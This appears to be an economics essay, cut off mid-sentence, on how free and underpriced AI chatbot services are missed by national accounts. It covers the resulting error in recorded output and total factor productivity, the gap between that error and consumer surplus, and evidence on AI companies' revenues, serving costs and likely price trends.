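# Free and underpriced AI products and the measurement of output and productivity

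## National accounts, total factor productivity and consumer surplus

Companies give away many artificial intelligence (AI) services and sell others for less than they cost to run. Official statistics on output and productivity measure such services poorly because they value most goods at the price the buyer pays. For example, when a woman uses the free version of OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, to turn rough notes into a letter to her landlord, national statisticians record no household spending on the service.

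When a woman uses a free AI product to help her write a letter, the national accounts record almost no output. She pays no money, so there is no sale to add to household spending. If the company shows her an advertisement, statisticians record the sale of the advertising space but not the help with the letter. They do count the inputs, including the hours of the salaried engineers who keep the service running and the costly data centre chips that do the computing, much as they would count labour and machines at a car plant.

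This mismatch is the basis of an argument about productivity:

1. Free and underpriced AI services are output, but statisticians leave much of that output unrecorded, because users pay nothing for it or too little. ("Underpriced" here means sold for less than the current cost of serving the user, leaving aside the cost of developing the model.)
2. Statisticians do record the labour and capital that produce the services. Recorded total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of combined labour and capital, therefore comes out too low.
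3. When companies later start to charge, the payments enter the statistics, and recorded TFP regains some of the lost ground even if nobody produces anything better than before.

Statisticians define output, price and productivity more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. Whether the argument holds, and how much it matters, depends on these definitions.

### GDP and value added

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the standard measure of a country's output. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US figures, defines it as the market value of the goods, services and structures that an economy produces in a given period. Statisticians can calculate it by adding up final users' spending, the incomes that people and firms earn from production, or the value added by every producer. The three totals should be equal, but they differ slightly because they are based on different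 data sources.

Value added is a producer's output minus its intermediate inputs, the goods and services it bought from others to make that output. If a tyre plant buys $150 of rubber and metal and sells a set of tyres for $400, its value added is $250. Subtracting these inputs prevents double counting, because the price of a finished car already includes the tyres, and the price of the tyres already includes the rubber. In 2012, the sales of all US industries totalled $29.2 trillion, while GDP was $16.3 trillion.

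An AI subscription can be final consumption or an intermediate input, depending on who buys it. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) classifies AI purchases this way. A consumer's personal ChatGPT subscription counts as final consumption and adds directly to GDP. Subscriptions that a company buys for its staff are an intermediate input and do not enter GDP directly, though they may well change the company's costs.

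The distinction between business and household use also applies to free services. *The Progression of “Free” Digital Content to AI* (Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik, 2026) gives the example of a salesperson who uses a free chatbot to translate a question into a customer's native language. Counting that service would add equally to the AI company's output and to the inputs of the salesperson's employer, with no direct effect on GDP. Counting a chatbot's help with a tenant's letter to a landlord would raise GDP, because a household consumed the service. The output missing from GDP therefore comes mainly from household use, while free use at work mostly obscures which industry produced the output.

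### Why the price paid

BEA values market output at the current market price, which it regards as a "rational and viable basis" for the purpose. The price must be "economically significant", meaning that it has a real influence on how much producers supply and how much buyers buy. The textbook reason for trusting such prices is that, in a competitive market, the price of a good settles near both the cost of making one more unit and the value the last buyer places on it. When a company serves millions of people below cost in the hope of later profit, its price no longer reflects its cost.

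Statisticians already value some output at something other than the price paid. They value the output of governments and nonprofit organisations at what it costs to produce. They also make imputations, which are values assigned to things that were not sold for money. The largest in the US accounts is for people who live in homes they own. BEA adds the rent that the owner could have charged a tenant, so that GDP does not fall when a tenant buys the house. Another covers bank services such as running a current account, which banks often provide for little or no fee and fund from the interest they keep.

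These rules have changed over time. In *National Income, 1929-1932*, Kuznets (1934) left the rental value of owner-occupied homes out of his estimates for the United States. Including it would have added about $2.7 billion for 1930, but he doubted that owning a home was participation in the nation's economic activity in the same recognised way as working for a wage. Statisticians now include this rental value but still leave out housework and the care of family members.

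A free chatbot from a profit-making company fits none of the exceptions, because the rule for governments and nonprofits does not apply to it and BEA makes no imputation for it. Nakamura and colleagues, two of whom work at BEA, write that in the standard accounts such services are "not tracked at all", because no transaction takes place between the company and the user. They also point out that the accounts already include some AI tools from governments and nonprofits, valued at cost, so whether a free service is left out depends on who runs it.

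Coyle and Poquiz (2025) observe in *Making AI Count*, however, that paying customers can be thought of as subsidising the free ones, as happens on many online platforms. To the extent that subscription prices cover the cost of the free tier, GDP already includes the money, but the figures do not show that non-paying households consumed anything. Most users of AI chatbots do not pay, though, and the claim of missing output is strongest where investors rather than subscribers fund the free tier, because GDP then includes no customer payment for it.

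### Price and quantity

Spending can rise because people buy more or because prices rise, but only buying more counts as growth in output. Statisticians can observe the change in spending directly, but they have to calculate economy-wide changes in quantity and price. They divide spending by a price index, called a deflator, to get real output, which is output with price changes removed. If households spend $100 million on AI subscriptions one year and $120 million the next, while the price index for subscriptions rises 5 percent, real output grows by about 14 percent (1.20 / 1.05 ≈ 1.14), not 20. For whole groups of products, BEA uses a Fisher formula, which averages two calculations, one weighted by the earlier period's spending and the other by the later period's.

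National accounts treat changes in quality as changes in quantity. If a subscription stays at $20 a month while the chatbot becomes twice as useful, a perfect deflator would fall by half and real output would double on unchanged spending. Actual deflators are less accurate. Coyle and Poquiz warn that when AI services improve without a matching rise in revenue, statisticians may systematically underestimate real output. Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, makes the general point that overstating inflation understates real output and productivity. This problem affects paid AI services, so it would remain even if every free service had a price.

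A free service poses a more basic problem. Zero spending divided by any price index is still zero, so no improvement in the deflator can bring the woman's letter into real output. When the company begins to charge, statisticians could treat the charge as a rise in the price of something people already had, in which case real output does not go up, or they could treat the paid service as a new product, in which case nearly all of the new spending becomes new real output. The third step of the argument relies on something close to the second treatment. A later rise in recorded TFP is a measured recovery if it comes from how output is priced or counted, and not from better production.

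### Total factor productivity

Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, is the most familiar productivity measure. It is easy to compute, but it can rise simply because workers have more machines. Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago writing for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), uses it for its simplicity but describes total factor productivity (TFP) as the more direct measure of what an economy can produce. Sytsma splits the growth of labour productivity into better-qualified labour, more capital per worker, and a remainder, which is TFP. A boom in data centres can thus raise output per hour without raising TFP.

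For the economy as a whole, the calculation is a subtraction:

TFP growth = real output growth − (labour's share of costs × growth in labour) − (capital's share of costs × growth in capital)

For a single industry, statisticians subtract the growth of intermediate inputs in the same way. They then combine the industries, giving more weight to larger ones.

Suppose real output grows by 3 percent in a year, hours worked by 1 percent and capital services by 3 percent. If labour accounts for 60 percent of costs and capital for 40 percent, combined inputs grow by 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 percent. TFP growth is the remaining 1.2 percent, while labour productivity grows by about 2 percent.

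Now suppose that households also received free AI services that year, and that including them would have put output growth at 3.2 percent. The 1.8 percent contribution from inputs already includes the engineers and chips behind those services, so true TFP growth was 1.4 percent and the published figure is 0.2 points too low. Because TFP growth is output growth minus the contribution from inputs, an error in output growth produces an equal error in TFP growth.

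Unpaid output distorts measured growth only when its share of true output changes. If free services made up a steady 1 percent of true output, recorded output would always be 1 percent too low, but its growth rate would be correct. Recorded TFP growth is too low only while unpaid output is growing faster than the rest of output, and it is too high while the unpaid share is shrinking, as might happen when companies start to charge.

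Syverson discusses a source of error in the remainder other than unpaid output. Firms put unmeasured effort into reorganising around a new technology, which makes recorded productivity too low at first and too high later. A low TFP figure alone is not enough to tell which of these errors is present, or whether there is any error.

### Consumer surplus

Most of the value that the woman with the letter got is what economists call consumer surplus, which is the most a buyer would pay for something minus what the buyer does pay. GDP is not meant to include consumer surplus.

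Consumer surplus can be measured using a demand curve. If five people would pay at most $40, $30, $20, $10 and $5 for a month of a chatbot, those amounts, from highest to lowest, form the demand curve. At a price of $20, three people subscribe and spend $60 in total. Their surplus is $20 plus $10 plus zero, or $30, which is the area below the demand curve and above the price line.

When the price falls from $20 to zero, all five people use the chatbot, and consumer surplus rises from $30 to $105, the whole area under the demand curve. Of the $75 gain, $60 is money the three subscribers no longer pay, and $15 is the benefit to the two people whom the old price kept out. Recorded consumption falls from $60 to zero, even though users are $75 better off.

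In *GDP-B*, a talk on a measure that would add estimates of such surplus to GDP growth, Brynjolfsson (2025) draws the same diagram for encyclopaedias, where the free Wikipedia displaced the paid Britannica. He also gives the example of photography. People took about 80 billion photographs in 2000 and 1.6 trillion in 2021, while the price per photograph fell from around 50 cents to zero, and the increase does not show up in GDP. The diagram also applies in reverse, when a company starts to charge $20 for a chatbot that was free. Recorded spending then rises by $60 and users lose $75.

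GDP leaves out the consumer surplus from every good, paid or free, so AI's surplus is not missing because AI is free. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* gives the example of being offered $10, $100 or $200 to give up coffee for a month. Your willingness to accept (WTA) is the smallest payment for which you would give up something you already have, and for coffee, many people's WTA would be well above what they spend. GDP includes only the spending. In surveys that Brynjolfsson reports, running water at home is among the things people value most, but household use of it adds only about the amount of the water bill to GDP. For video and music streaming, he puts the surplus at $166 a month on top of the $31 that the average person pays. He calls these results very preliminary, but they need not be exact to show that a paid service can leave a large surplus outside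 GDP.

Simon Kuznets, who helped build the national accounts and wrote the US Department of Commerce's *National Income, 1929-32* (1934), cautioned that a nation's welfare "can scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income", a line that Brynjolfsson quotes.

Discussions of AI often treat the two omissions as one. In a newspaper article excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), Avinash Collis and Brynjolfsson say that the surplus from AI is absent from GDP because most of the benefit goes to users rather than companies. That is correct, but GDP also excludes the consumer surplus from ordinary goods such as coffee. Brookings' *Counting AI* lists consumer surplus and free or bundled AI services as parts of a single reason why the economic effect of AI looks too small.

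Suppose a woman would pay up to $50 a month for a free chatbot that costs the company $8 a month to provide to her. If she paid the $8, statisticians would add it to household consumption, and there would be recorded output to set against the inputs. The other $42, her consumer surplus, would stay out of GDP, as does her surplus on coffee and tap water. On this reckoning, only the $8 bears on the claim that recorded TFP is too low. The $42 is a measure of her gain, which TFP is not meant to capture. Published estimates of the consumer surplus from AI are many times the revenue of the companies that sell it, so treating them as missing output gives a far larger productivity error than the argument can support.

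## What users pay for AI, what it costs to provide, and where prices are heading

The $8 a month in that example is invented. AI companies do not publish what they spend on serving one user, so outsiders estimate it from card records, press reports of company accounts and, since Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models) filed to sell shares in the autumn of 2026, a prospectus. The argument about productivity depends on many users paying less than it costs to serve them, and its last step depends on them paying more later.

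### Who pays

The largest body of evidence on households that pay for AI is American. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) uses 114 billion credit and debit card transactions by 174 million consumers, from January 2021 to April 2026, to identify payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok). In April 2026, about 2.9 percent of consumers paid at least one of these providers, with 2.4 percent paying OpenAI and 0.5 percent paying Anthropic. Nearly all of those who paid were on basic plans that cost $30 a month or less. People who earned more than $200,000 a year were 1.7 times as likely to pay as people who earned less than $50,000, and people under 55 were 1.8 times as likely to pay as people 55 and over.

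Other card data show a share of the same order of magnitude. The bank PNC finds that about 2 percent of US households pay for AI, most of them $20 a month, according to CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*. Consumer Edge, which sells card-spending data, reports that the share roughly doubled in a year. If 2.9 percent of the roughly 270 million US adults paid $20 a month, they would spend about $1.9 billion a year, or less than 0.01 percent of GDP.

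Card records miss people whose employers pay for them and people in the rest of the world. OpenAI had about 50 million subscribers in June 2026, according to Michigan Public (2026), and more than 100 million paying users by the end of September, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Bloomberg. The two counts may differ in scope, for instance in whether they include workplace accounts. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) reports that ChatGPT already had around 900 million weekly users in December 2025, so even on the higher figure roughly nine users in ten pay nothing. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told Michigan Public that he sees room to quadruple the number of payers, but that subscribers will always be a minority and a free version will stay.

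Households also account for a shrinking share of AI companies' revenue. Consumer subscriptions brought in about 75 percent of OpenAI's revenue in 2024 and 60 percent at the start of 2026, according to estimates that Egan and colleagues cite, and about half by the third quarter. At Anthropic the consumer share is around 20 percent. The industry is therefore moving toward earning most of its revenue from sales of intermediate inputs.

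### What the revenue covers

An AI company pays for inference, or running trained models, for both paying and free users. It also pays for research and for training the next model. It can charge its customers far more than their own requests cost and still lose billions of dollars a year.

The most detailed public estimate is for OpenAI in late 2025. Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that has commercial relationships with both OpenAI and Anthropic, estimate that OpenAI earned about $6 billion and spent about $4 billion on inference in the four months from August to December, when GPT-5 was its leading model. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of running the models, was therefore about 30 percent, with a plausible range of 25 to 45 percent. Software companies typically keep 60 to 80 percent. Staff, marketing and administration cost roughly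 another $1.7 billion, so OpenAI was close to breaking even before any spending on research. It probably made a loss once it had paid Microsoft about a fifth of its revenue, as their deal required.

Sevilla and colleagues had no direct figure for inference spending in those months, so they estimated it from a reported margin for all of 2025, assuming that this spending rose in step with revenue. The 30 percent figure is therefore no more reliable than the press reports it is based on.

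The $4 billion includes the free tier. OpenAI reportedly spent more than $8 billion on inference in 2025, about $4.5 billion of it on paying users and the remaining 40 to 50 percent on free users. Its revenue that year was about $13.1 billion, so inference for paying customers cost roughly 34 cents for each dollar they paid. On average, OpenAI did not underprice its service to those customers, and the revenue left after that cost was more than enough to cover inference for free users.

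This weakens the argument in one respect, because GDP may already include the money where paying customers fund the free tier, as Coyle and Poquiz point out. If OpenAI had stopped all research in 2025, its revenue would still have covered the computing for both paying and free users. That is a fair reason to say that investors were funding the research, although money is fungible and their billions could also be counted as paying for the free tier.

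The large losses come from research. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent about $15 billion on research and development in 2025, around $5 billion of it in the four months before GPT-5 came out. GPT-5 brought in about $2 billion of gross profit during its four months in the lead. They admit that the choice of window is arbitrary, because earlier models and failed experiments also contributed to GPT-5, but another reasonable window would change the result only if it reduced the research cost by more than half.

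OpenAI's revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10 billion in the third, while its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). The loss for each dollar of revenue fell from about $1.50 to $1.09. Including stock-based pay would add $2.6 billion to the loss (金融界, 2026, *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大*). These totals don't separate inference from research, so the loss is not evidence that OpenAI's customers pay less than it costs to serve them.

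Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses, had revenue of $16.96 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, according to Dina. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but Sacra, which researches technology companies, attributes $21.9 billion of that to non-cash changes in the value of convertible notes and other financing instruments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, makes the same point about the first half of the year, when Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion.

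Sacra also puts Anthropic's total spending on computing and infrastructure in the quarter at $9.86 billion. That includes training, so it is an upper limit on the computing cost of serving customers. Even if all of it had gone to serving customers, about 42 cents of each dollar of revenue would have been left. The true margin could be somewhat lower than this suggests, because Anthropic's revenue includes sales through cloud partners, which keep a share.

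In 2024 Anthropic spent $1.94 on computing for every dollar of revenue, according to the investor Tunguz. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that in 2025 the company spent $2.7 billion on inference and $4.1 billion on training, against revenue of $4.5 billion.

| Company and period | Revenue | Cost of running models | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $4.0 billion | $2.4 billion | 40% |
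| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | about $8.8 billion | 33% |
| Anthropic, 2024 | not given | $1.94 per dollar of revenue | −94% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.5 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | at most $9.9 billion | at least about 42% |

Anthropic sold AI below cost, in the strict sense, as recently as 2024, but it seems to have stopped. At both companies, only the free service clearly remains underpriced.

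### Subscribers who use their whole allowance

A company's average margin can hide large losses on some customers. In June 2026 SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, bought each of the subscriptions that OpenAI and Anthropic sell and ran long coding tasks on them until it hit the weekly limits. It then calculated what the same usage would have cost through an API, the interface that lets programmers connect their own software to a model. API customers pay by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. SmarterX's *Is the Era of Affordable AI Over?* reports that a $200-a-month Claude plan supplied up to about $8,000 of tokens a month at API prices, and a $200 ChatGPT plan about $14,000.

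These amounts are list prices, though press coverage has tended to treat them as the companies' costs. TechSpot, for example, presents them as a measure of the gap between revenue and the cost of computing. SemiAnalysis's break-even figures imply much lower costs. By those figures, Anthropic breaks even on a $200 subscriber who uses about 10 percent of the allowance, so full use would cost it about $2,000, a quarter of the $8,000. This fits SemiAnalysis's calculation that the company's return on a subscriber who uses the full allowance is minus 900 percent, a loss of $1,800 on a payment of $200.

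The same arithmetic implies that Anthropic keeps about 75 cents of each dollar that metered customers pay. Goedecke, a blogger who has tried to estimate inference costs from chip prices, thinks margins of 70 to 80 percent are very plausible. He estimates a cost of about $1 per million tokens, compared with the $4.50 that OpenAI charges for one of its small models. He also cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which has claimed a margin of a little over 80 percent on inference. Any such estimate is rough because outsiders do not know how large the American companies' models are, but the figures are consistent with the roughly 66 percent of revenue from paying customers that OpenAI seems to have kept in 2025.

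Anthropic breaks even on its two cheaper plans when subscribers use 20 percent of their allowance, and OpenAI starts to lose money on its equivalent plans above 11.4 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall*. Whether a plan makes money depends only on average use, so Anthropic would break even on the $200 Claude plan if 10 percent of subscribers used their full allowance and the rest used nothing. Paul Roetzer, the head of SmarterX, guesses that the top 5 or 10 percent of users consume more than 90 percent of the tokens, with light users subsidizing them, but neither company has published how use is distributed among its subscribers.

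Much of the heaviest use is probably for work. People who exhaust a $200 plan on long coding tasks are mostly programmers. If their employers pay for the plan, it is an intermediate input, so pricing it below cost leaves little GDP unmeasured. Households mostly have a free account or a $20 plan.

### Reasons to expect higher prices

A company that loses more than $10 billion a quarter has an obvious reason to charge more. Sevilla and colleagues compare the AI companies to Uber, which accumulated a deficit of $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year, in 2023. Investors accepted those losses because they expected Uber to win its market and then find a way to make money.

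AI companies can also raise what heavy users pay without changing advertised prices. They can tighten weekly limits, move customers from flat plans to metered billing, or reserve the newest models for people who pay by the token, which SemiAnalysis expects some of them to do. Businesses have so far accepted metered bills. In May 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Flexes Pricing Power as Its Customers Willingly Eat the Cost* described customers who were absorbing the expense. SemiAnalysis asked large companies whether they were now rationing tokens and concluded that Anthropic's metered revenue was at very little risk for the rest of the year, because the top tenth of customers supply most of it. Meta, whose bill comes to at least $50,000 a year per employee at list prices, accounts for only 3 to 5 percent of Anthropic's sales by SemiAnalysis's estimate.

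However, SmarterX reports that even Meta, one of the biggest spenders, plans to give staff token budgets from 2027 and has warned about 6,000 employees of an "exponential increase" in usage. A customer that sets a budget has started to respond to price, which makes further price increases harder to pass on.

For people on the free tier, advertising is the more likely change. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier called them a last resort. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by August the advertising business was on course for $1 billion a year. Sevilla and colleagues had estimated in January that advertising could bring in $2 billion to $15 billion a year with no growth in users. Inference for the free tier cost OpenAI about $4 billion in 2025 and very likely costs more now,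 so advertising at the August rate covers at most a quarter of that cost. If it grows enough, advertising could cover the whole cost while users still pay nothing.

Computing is also scarce, which raises costs for every provider at once. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), the cost of computing is falling but usage is growing faster, so total spending keeps climbing. The largest cloud companies were on course to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026 and still could not meet demand. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimated in May that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. Hardware prices had started to rise. SemiAnalysis found that the price of renting an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, for a year had risen 40 percent from its low in October 2025, and that memory prices had risen sixfold in a year.

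The shortage has already reduced Anthropic's margins. Its revenue was 2.08 times its computing bill in the second quarter of 2026 and 1.72 times in the third, a drop the company blamed mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity. But Jason Li of Epoch AI calculates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, nearly twice as fast as raw computing power. That growth could ease the shortage unless demand from agents grows even faster.

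### Reasons to expect lower prices

The most recent large price change came in the third quarter of 2026, when OpenAI made aggressive cuts. Dina reports that the cuts, along with new models and a push into agents, helped restart the company's growth.

Egan and colleagues give the most systematic reason to expect competition to continue. They used the card data to estimate a model of how consumers choose among AI services and how companies set prices. Someone who pays for both ChatGPT and Claude may simply like AI a lot, or may find that each service makes the other more useful. In the second case, companies would have more freedom to raise prices, because neither service could easily replace the other. Egan and colleagues distinguish the two explanations by following the same consumers over time.

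Egan and colleagues find that consumers differ a lot in how much they value AI but much less in which company they prefer. Someone who values ChatGPT tends to value Claude too, and consumers increasingly treat the services as substitutes. Consumers are also highly sensitive to price. Apart from the model's estimates, fewer people now hold several subscriptions, and switching rises when a company releases a major new model. Egan and colleagues conclude that companies will have limited power over prices unless one of them gains a lasting lead in quality, and that consumers will keep a large share of the gains.

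Between 20 and 45 percent of AI subscribers are still with the same provider after a year, depending on the company, which is lower than for many other subscriptions. PNC's analysts call AI subscriptions "stickier" than before and report an average length of seven months. The two findings are fairly close. If subscribers left at a constant monthly rate, those retention rates would mean an average stay of about 8 to 16 months, and PNC's average is probably too short because many of the subscriptions it covers are recent and still running.

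Egan and colleagues study people who pay or might pay for a plan, and leave out free accounts and business contracts. People who chose a free account are presumably even more sensitive to price, so a company that closed its free tier could expect most of them to switch to a rival's.

Competition keeps prices close to cost, which prevents a company from adding a large margin, but it does not keep prices below cost once investors stop paying the difference. If chip rental prices rise 40 percent for every provider, they can all pass on some of the increase, and customers will have nowhere cheaper to go. The model is therefore good evidence against ChatGPT costing $100 a month because people cannot do without it, but weaker evidence against an increase that makes heavy users pay what it costs to serve them.

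Customers may still be able to switch to cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can run because their developers publish the trained model. Tom's Hardware reports that firms are turning to open-source and Chinese models to stretch their budgets. Many tasks also do not need the strongest model. Demirer examines usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models, and on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and finds that most of it goes to models well below the most intelligent available, so mid-range models compete for a large part of the market. China's six leading AI firms still earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. But a cheap alternative can restrain prices without winning many sales, because sellers have to keep customers who could switch to it.

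### The price of a plan and the price of a capability

A $20 ChatGPT subscription gives access to far better models in 2026 than it did in 2023. Measuring how fast AI is getting cheaper therefore requires comparing the cost of the same level of performance at different dates.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five standard AI tests, or benchmarks, over the past three years. The tests cover mathematics, science and games such as chess. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, a smaller OpenAI model did equally well for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold fall. On average across the tests, the price of a given level of performance fell by 47 percent a quarter, or about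 13-fold a year.

The price of a given level of AI performance fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in games. Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new, at about 75-fold a year, and slow to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competition removes it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that vary even more, from about 3-fold a year on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold a year at some levels of performance. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. Tests with right answers leave out the retries and human checking that open-ended work requires.

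Nils Lehr objected in a comment under the article that AI companies are losing money, so part of the fall in price may be a subsidy rather than better technology. OpenAI now spends about $2.09 for every dollar it takes in. If its prices covered all its costs two years ago and the whole shortfall has opened up since, prices that covered all costs would have fallen about 81-fold over the two years instead of 169-fold, or 9-fold a year instead of 13-fold. Even this overstates the correction, because much of the shortfall comes from research spending, and metered prices appear to be well above the cost of inference. Most of the fall therefore does not come from subsidy.

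The cost of serving a customer depends on how much they use as well as on the price of each task. If the price of a task falls 13-fold in a year while a subscriber asks for 20 times as much work, the cost of serving that subscriber rises by about half. Something like this is happening across the industry. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about 4-fold a year and OpenAI's about 3-fold, although part of that spending is for training.

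SemiAnalysis expects that companies will soon be able to serve a model as good as Claude Opus 4.8 at a profit for $20 a month. A household that uses such a model to write letters and plan holidays could then go from losing the company money to making it money at the same price, but a programmer who always wants the newest model and runs it for hours will stay expensive to serve.

Prices will therefore probably move differently for different users. Basic plans are likely to stay near $20 to $30, because consumers switch easily and a fixed level of service keeps getting cheaper to supply. Heavy users will probably pay more in total because of tighter limits and metered billing, even as the price of each token falls. Free accounts will probably remain, with more advertising. This forecast doesn't fit the third step of the productivity argument well, because most households would have no new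 charge to enter in the accounts. The gap between what they pay and what they cost to serve would close mainly through falling costs and advertising.

Two developments could upset it. One company could build a lasting lead in quality, which Egan and colleagues name as the condition for real pricing power, and charge households much more. Or investors could lose patience before costs have fallen far enough, and several companies could cut back their free tiers at about the same time, leaving users with fewer free alternatives.

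## How a zero or below-cost price lowers recorded output and productivity

The computers that run a free chatbot often belong to another company. Carpinelli and colleagues point out that OpenAI and Anthropic do not own large data centres, so they rent computing from cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. The cost of the free service enters the national accounts through this rent.

Suppose an AI company runs a free chatbot for households. Over a year it pays a cloud provider $8 million for computing and pays its own engineers $2 million. Suppose also that the cloud provider buys nothing from other firms. The cloud provider has sold $8 million of services, so its value added rises by $8 million. The AI company has bought $8 million of intermediate inputs and sold nothing, so its value added falls by $8 million. The two changes cancel, so the chatbot adds nothing to GDP.

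The other two ways of calculating GDP give the same answer. On the expenditure side, household spending does not change because households pay nothing. On the income side, the cloud provider's staff and owners earn $8 million and the engineers earn $2 million, but the AI company's $10 million loss cancels both. Investors cover the loss, but statisticians treat their money as finance, not as income from production. If the AI company owned its data centres, as Google does, its value added would be zero instead of minus $8 million, and total GDP would be the same.

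Productivity statisticians still count the engineers' hours as labor input, and they count the cloud provider's chips as capital input in every year the chips run. The chips entered GDP only once, as investment, in the year the provider bought them, and in the US, subtracting imports cancels a large share of that contribution.

### An economy with $1,000 million of inputs

In a hypothetical small economy, labour and capital worth $1,000 million a year produce goods that sell for $1,000 million, so output per unit of input, or TFP, is 1. If $10 million of those inputs move from making other goods to running the chatbot, the output of other goods falls to $990 million. Recorded output then depends on the value statisticians enter for the chatbot.

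| Value entered for the chatbot ($ million) | Other goods | Cloud provider's value added | AI company's value added | Recorded output | Recorded TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (free) | 990 | 8 | −8 | 990 | 0.990 |
| 5 (sold at half its cost) | 990 | 8 | −3 | 995 | 0.995 |
| 10 (sold at its cost) | 990 | 8 | 2 | 1,000 | 1.000 |
| 30 (what users say it is worth) | 990 | 8 | 22 | 1,020 | 1.020 |

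In every row, the same engineers and chips give the same answers to the same people. If a university ran the chatbot, statisticians would value its output at cost and record $1,000 million, even though users paid nothing.

Of the $30 million in the last row, $10 million is the cost of the service and $20 million is consumer surplus. The row leaves out consumer surplus on the other $990 million of goods, so it doesn't show that moving inputs into the chatbot raised productivity by 2 percent. The goods that households gave up may have been worth just as much to them. The relevant comparison for TFP is between $990 million and $1,000 million, so recorded TFP is 1 percent too low.

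### The size of the error

Let *c* be the cost of serving one user for a year, *p* what the user pays, *q* the number of users and *Y* GDP. Statisticians record *pq* for a service that costs *cq* to produce, so recorded output is too low by (*c* − *p*)*q*. They record the inputs in full. The level of TFP is therefore too low by about

(*c* − *p*)*q* / *Y*.

If a free chatbot has a million users who cost $10 each to serve, the error is $10 million / $1,000 million, or 1 percent. Charging each user $5 would halve the error.

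Recorded growth depends on how this share changes. Recorded TFP is true TFP multiplied by (1 − *s*), where *s* is the share, so recorded growth is roughly true growth minus the increase in *s*. Suppose that true TFP grows 1 percent every year, and that the unpaid share starts at zero and is 0.2 percent of GDP in the first year, 0.6 percent in the second and third, and 0.3 percent in the fourth. Recorded growth is then 0.8, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.3 percent. It is correct in the third year, although the level of recorded TFP is still 0.6 percent too low, and it is too high in the fourth year because the share falls.

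The formula assumes that a service is worth what it costs to provide. In the earlier example, five people would pay at most $40, $30, $20, $10 and $5 for a month of a chatbot. If it costs $8 a month to serve each of them and the chatbot is free, all five use it, and the formula puts the missing output at $40. If the company charged $8, the fifth person would leave and the company would sell $32. Serving that person uses $8 of labour and capital to provide something worth $5. Valuing the service at cost hides this, so the formula overstates the missing output more when more free users would leave at a price that covered the cost. Statisticians accept the same weakness when they value government services at cost. Nobody knows how many free users would pay the running cost of the service, because no large company has offered it at that price.

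The other main assumption is that unit cost stays steady relative to the prices of other goods. Suppose that the cost of a given quality of answer halves in a year while people ask for twice as many. The company spends the same amount, so the unpaid share of GDP does not change, but real output of the service doubles. If the share is 0.1 percent, recorded growth is too low by between 0.05 and 0.1 percentage points, depending on whether the new or the old prices set the weights. In general, recorded growth is too low by the increase in the share plus the share multiplied by the rate at which the service gets cheaper. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that the price of running AI at a given level of performance falls about 16-fold a year, so the second term could matter more than the share itself, though its size depends almost entirely on the deflator.

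The formula also assumes that every user is a resident household and that every dollar the AI company spends is a cost of serving users. Real AI services often don't meet these conditions.

### Free AI at work

Now suppose that firms, rather than households, use the $10 million chatbot, and that it helps them produce $10 million more goods. Recorded output is 990 + 10, or $1,000 million, and recorded TFP is correct even though the chatbot still has no price. If it helps them produce $15 million more, recorded output is $1,005 million, and the economy has become more productive. If it helps them produce only $4 million more, recorded output is $994 million, and the chatbot was a poor use of $10 million. Statisticians do not have to guess what the chatbot is worth, because the firms' customers pay for the extra goods.

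The error appears when statisticians divide GDP among industries. In *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak of BEA give the example of a software designer who pays $25 for an AI code generator and uses it to write a program that sells for $100. The AI provider's value added is $25, the designer's is $75, and GDP is $100. If the provider gave the generator away, its value added would be zero, the designer's would be $100, and GDP would still be $100. The designer would seem to produce $100 of software with only $75 of labour and capital, so its productivity would look a third too high, while the provider would seem to use $25 of labour and capital to produce nothing.

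To combine industries, Nakamura and colleagues use Domar weights, which are each industry's total output divided by GDP:

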